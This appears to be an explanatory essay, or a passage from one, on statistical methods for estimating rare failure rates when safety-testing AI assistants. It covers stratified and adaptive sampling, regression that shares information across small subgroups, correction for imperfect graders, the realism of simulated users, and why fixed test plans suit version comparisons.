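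The failure rate is the product of the shares kept at each step and the share of the final set that fails. If the tester keeps a tenth of the cases at each of two steps, and a tenth of the final set fails, the rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With 1,000 ordinary runs, the standard error of such a rate is about as large as the rate. Three steps with 333 independent runs each would lower the standard error to about 28% of the rate. The real error is larger because the later cases are variations on the earlier ones, so the runs are not independent.

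Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce excessively long answers. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also measured repetitive output in the open-weight models. A program can count the words in an answer, but measuring harm to a user requires a grader, whose severity scores may be unreliable. They also used artificial prompts, made by turning random numbers into text with another model's vocabulary. Changing that model changed the estimated probabilities, so they warn against treating their results as deployment rates. A safety tester using this method would need a way to alter a user profile slightly while keeping it realistic.

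*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer. The method repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks. However, the method uses the model's internal representations, so an outside tester who sees only the replies can't apply it.

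Graded scores can mislead the search, because a score may only track something that often accompanies the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore recommends settling the definition of a failure before choosing the search signal. For example, a severity score that rises whenever a conversation mentions self-harm would steer runs towards users who mention it, including those the assistant helps well. The tester should use such a score only to choose runs, and report failures under the original definition.

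### Too many small strata

A tester can also have too little data to learn from when there are too many strata. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients drawn from hospital records. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups formed by gender, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients.

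The budget limits the number of runs, even though simulated users are plentiful. Dividing 1,000 runs among 32 strata gives each about 31. Even if every stratum had the same failure rate of 2.2%, about half would show no failures, and in about six out of ten such tests at least one stratum would show three or more, an observed rate of nearly 10% or higher. A bandit algorithm would therefore begin by allocating runs according to chance differences between strata.

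The usual remedy is to share information between similar strata. Herlihy and colleagues' *structured regression* predicts each group's rate as a sum of effects:

predicted rate = baseline + effect of age + effect of gender + effect of ethnicity + effect specific to this combination

The regression penalises large effects, so it estimates a large effect only if the data support it strongly enough. With no penalty, the predictions equal the observed rates, while a very large penalty gives every group the same predicted rate. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, selects a penalty between these extremes.

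In repeated samples from the hospital records, this method was much more accurate than the observed rates, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Simpler shrinkage methods had similar accuracy, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

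*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of additive structure but can also borrow results from other tests of the same model. One experiment evaluated an income classifier in 50 US states and territories. When each had only a tenth of its data, sharing results roughly halved the typical error and made the estimates worse in only two places. Results from even one other test helped. A safety tester might borrow results from an earlier version of the assistant in the same way, if the two versions fail with similar users.

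### How sharing can hide a bad stratum

The assumption that groups are similar can fail in the groups that matter most. A calorie deficit may be safe advice for most teenagers and for most adults with a past eating disorder, but dangerous for a teenager who has just had one. The table shows a purely additive model, with effects for age and history but none for their combination, fitted to invented results that match the true rates.

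**Invented example: an additive model with few runs in one group**

| Group | Runs | True failure rate | Estimate from the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, no eating disorder | 200 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Adults, past eating disorder | 200 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Teenagers, no eating disorder | 200 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Teenagers, past eating disorder | 10 | 20% | 3.5% |

The model fits the 600 runs in the safe groups and attributes the last group's two failures in ten runs mostly to chance. A regulator with an 8% limit would pass that group. A bandit that allocated runs using these estimates would also give the group fewer runs than its observed failure rate warrants, so the error could persist. If the group also had 200 runs, the model would estimate its failure rate at 15%.

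Both published methods include an effect for each combination, so they can recover from this error as data accumulate. But with ten runs, they may still shrink the effect heavily. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards smaller differences between groups and can make a system look fairer than it is. They advise readers to check the confidence intervals as well as the estimates.

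Statistical tests can miss combination effects when samples are small. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in how often the hospital model missed high-risk patients, but they attribute this to small samples and do not conclude that the groups fared equally. A tester with reason to suspect a particular combination should make it a separate stratum with its own minimum number of runs, and publish the raw counts beside the smoothed rates.

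### A grader that makes mistakes

More runs do not help if the grader is wrong in the same way each time. For example, a grader might catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of safe runs. In the first stratum, where the true failure rate is 1%, it would correctly flag 0.9% of all runs and wrongly flag 1.98%.

**Invented example: the running example with an imperfect grader**

| Stratum | True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Share of flags that are false |
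|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.8% | 52% |
| 3 | 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 10.8% | 17% |
| 5 | 30% | 28.4% | 5% |
| Overall | 2.2% | 3.9% | 50% |

The reported rate is too high in the safe strata and too low in the most dangerous one. If all true rates were ten times lower, the overall reported rate would be 2.2%, and 91% of the grader's flags would be false.

These errors leave the order of the strata unchanged, because the grader is equally unreliable everywhere. A bandit misallocates the budget when false alarms are concentrated in one stratum, as in the earlier example of the fourth stratum. At the original rates, the grader would have to flag about 28% of safe runs in the first stratum to make it look worse than the fifth. If the rates were ten times lower, flagging 5% would be enough to shift most of the budget to the safest users. Selection probabilities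 and a reserved sample would not reveal the mistake, because the same grader marks those runs too.

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

*c* is the share of failures that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of safe runs that it flags. The correction depends heavily on *f*. If the tester believed *f* was 1% instead of 2%, the first stratum's corrected rate would be 2.1% instead of 1%. Believing *c* was 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate only from 1% to 1.1%. Measuring an *f* of 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes nearly 800 safe conversations that a person has checked.

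In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set that only a model has graded. They estimate the failure rate jointly with *c* and *f*, using the human labels to restrict those two to plausible ranges. The stratified version does this in each stratum and takes the weighted average. It lowered the squared error, compared with the best alternative in each experiment, by up to about 23% on a dataset of toxic comments and by slightly more than 30% on a dataset of unsafe answers. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

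The strata in these experiments were bands of the judge's confidence, not groups of users. The formulas also allow user groups, but each group would need its own human labels, and a small group might have few. The method also assumes independent random samples, so it suits a reserved sample better than adaptive runs. If the plausible ranges are wrong, the estimate stays biased however many runs the model grades. Shen and colleagues prove that when failures are rare, most of this bias comes from errors in *f*. At a failure rate of 1%, an error in *f* adds 99 times as much bias as an equal error in *c*.

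A simpler remedy is for a person to read every flagged conversation. In 1,000 runs drawn by population weight, the grader would flag about 39. Checking them removes the false alarms and leaves an estimated failure rate of about 2.0%, which is slightly low because the grader misses a tenth of the failures. If the tester gives the bandit the corrected verdicts during the test, the bandit also stops allocating runs based on false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find, because only about one in 440 passed runs contains one.

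### Simulated users who do not behave like real ones

A correct grader can still be judging an unrealistic conversation. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for mathematics tutoring or writing, then had GPT-4o simulate the users. With a basic prompt that asked it to reason first, the simulator wrote about 90 words per message in the tutoring task, while real people wrote 16. It was also too polite and explained its reasoning too fully.

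Profiles describing the real users' knowledge and style shortened the messages to about 24 words. They raised the correlation between the assistants' ratings in simulated and real conversations from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. But longer profiles made the simulator worse at following the instructions about interaction style, and it still missed traits such as grammar mistakes and sentence fragments.

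These correlations compare only the order of ratings, so they would not change if a simulator halved every failure rate. Dou and colleagues also derived their profiles from conversations with the people they were simulating, but a tester who invents profiles for users in crisis has no such conversations to check them against.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 assistants on 806 tasks, varying the simulated user while keeping the task the same. In five of the six domains, a model audited whether each simulated user kept to the assigned persona and facts, and on average 95.7% of conversations passed. Deng and colleagues state that such audits do not establish that the simulated users behave like people. The 4.3% audit failure rate is nearly twice the overall failure rate in the running example, so faulty conversations could noticeably distort a test for rare harm.

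How much a simulated user discloses can affect an assistant's score. In the health tasks, all 20 assistants covered more of the questions a good consultation should include when the user was informed and forthcoming than when the user was private and hurried. The average gap was seven points out of 100. If a simulator makes people in crisis more forthcoming than they really are, the assistant may look safer with them than it is.

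Adaptive allocation can't reduce the error that arises when simulated users produce failures at a different rate than real users. If the true failure rate of the fifth stratum is 30%, but its simulated users produce failures only 20% of the time, the typical error is 10.4 percentage points with 200 runs and 10.1 with 1,000. The tester would do better to spend some of the budget on comparing simulated conversations with real ones, at least in the strata that matter most.

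### Systems and graders that change during the test

Most of the methods assume that the system and the grader stay the same throughout the test. But a company may update a hosted assistant partway through, or the model behind the grader may change. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the models that play the users and grade the results in their benchmark varied between runs.

With a fixed plan in random order, such a change affects all groups about equally. An adaptive plan can make it look like a difference between groups. For example, suppose two groups both fail 10% of the time before an update halfway through the test and 20% of the time after it. The first group gets 400 of its 500 runs before the update. The second gets 400 of its 500 runs after it, because it looked worse by chance early on. The observed failure rates are then 12% and 18%, even though the groups were equally at risk.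 If each group's runs had been split evenly before and after the update, both rates would be 15%.

Inverse-probability weighting can correct this error. If each run goes to the first group with probability 80% before the update and 20% after it, the weighted rate for each group is 15% on average. But that figure averages over the two versions and may not match the rate for either one. Greece's border system handled changing infection rates by discarding old results, but a tester with 1,000 runs can rarely spare the data.

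Guarding against changes in the assistant or grader is easier than correcting for them. The tester can request a fixed version of the assistant, save every transcript and regrade them all at the end with one version of the grader. Repeating a few standard cases every day helps detect unannounced updates. But regrading can't recover runs that the adaptive method has already assigned to the wrong groups because the grader changed.

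### The case for a fixed plan

Adaptive testing also takes longer. If each conversation lasts ten minutes, choosing 1,000 runs one at a time takes almost a week, while a fixed plan could finish in ten minutes with enough computing capacity to run every conversation at once. Choosing runs in batches of 100 takes about an hour and 40 minutes, so delay is a strong objection only to choosing runs one at a time. The advantage of adaptive testing also shrinks at large budgets, which is another reason not to wait.

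Like a reserved sample, a fixed plan is easy to audit, because an outsider only has to compare the planned and actual numbers of runs in each stratum.

Fixed plans are also better for comparing versions of an assistant, because every version can face the same cases. Dou and colleagues used one set of profiles for all 18 assistants in their final comparison for this reason. Suppose a new version lowers the overall failure rate from 2.2% to 1.1%. With 1,000 separate random cases for each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.57 percentage points. If both versions get the same 1,000 cases, and the new one fails only where the old one did, the standard error falls to 0.33 points. Bandits run separately on each version would respond to different failures, so they would choose different cases and lose much of this advantage.

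Developers may make a system pass reused test cases without fixing the underlying fault. To reduce this risk, a tester can keep some cases secret, or keep the same allocation among strata but draw new cases for each version. The second option loses the benefit of comparing versions on the same cases.

A fixed plan can use the results from one version to set how many runs each stratum gets in the test of the next, with a minimum for strata that looked safe. This gives the tester some of the benefit of adaptive allocation while still allowing all the runs within each test to be done in parallel. It works less well when a new version begins to fail with a different group of users, since the tester can't shift runs to that group until the following test.
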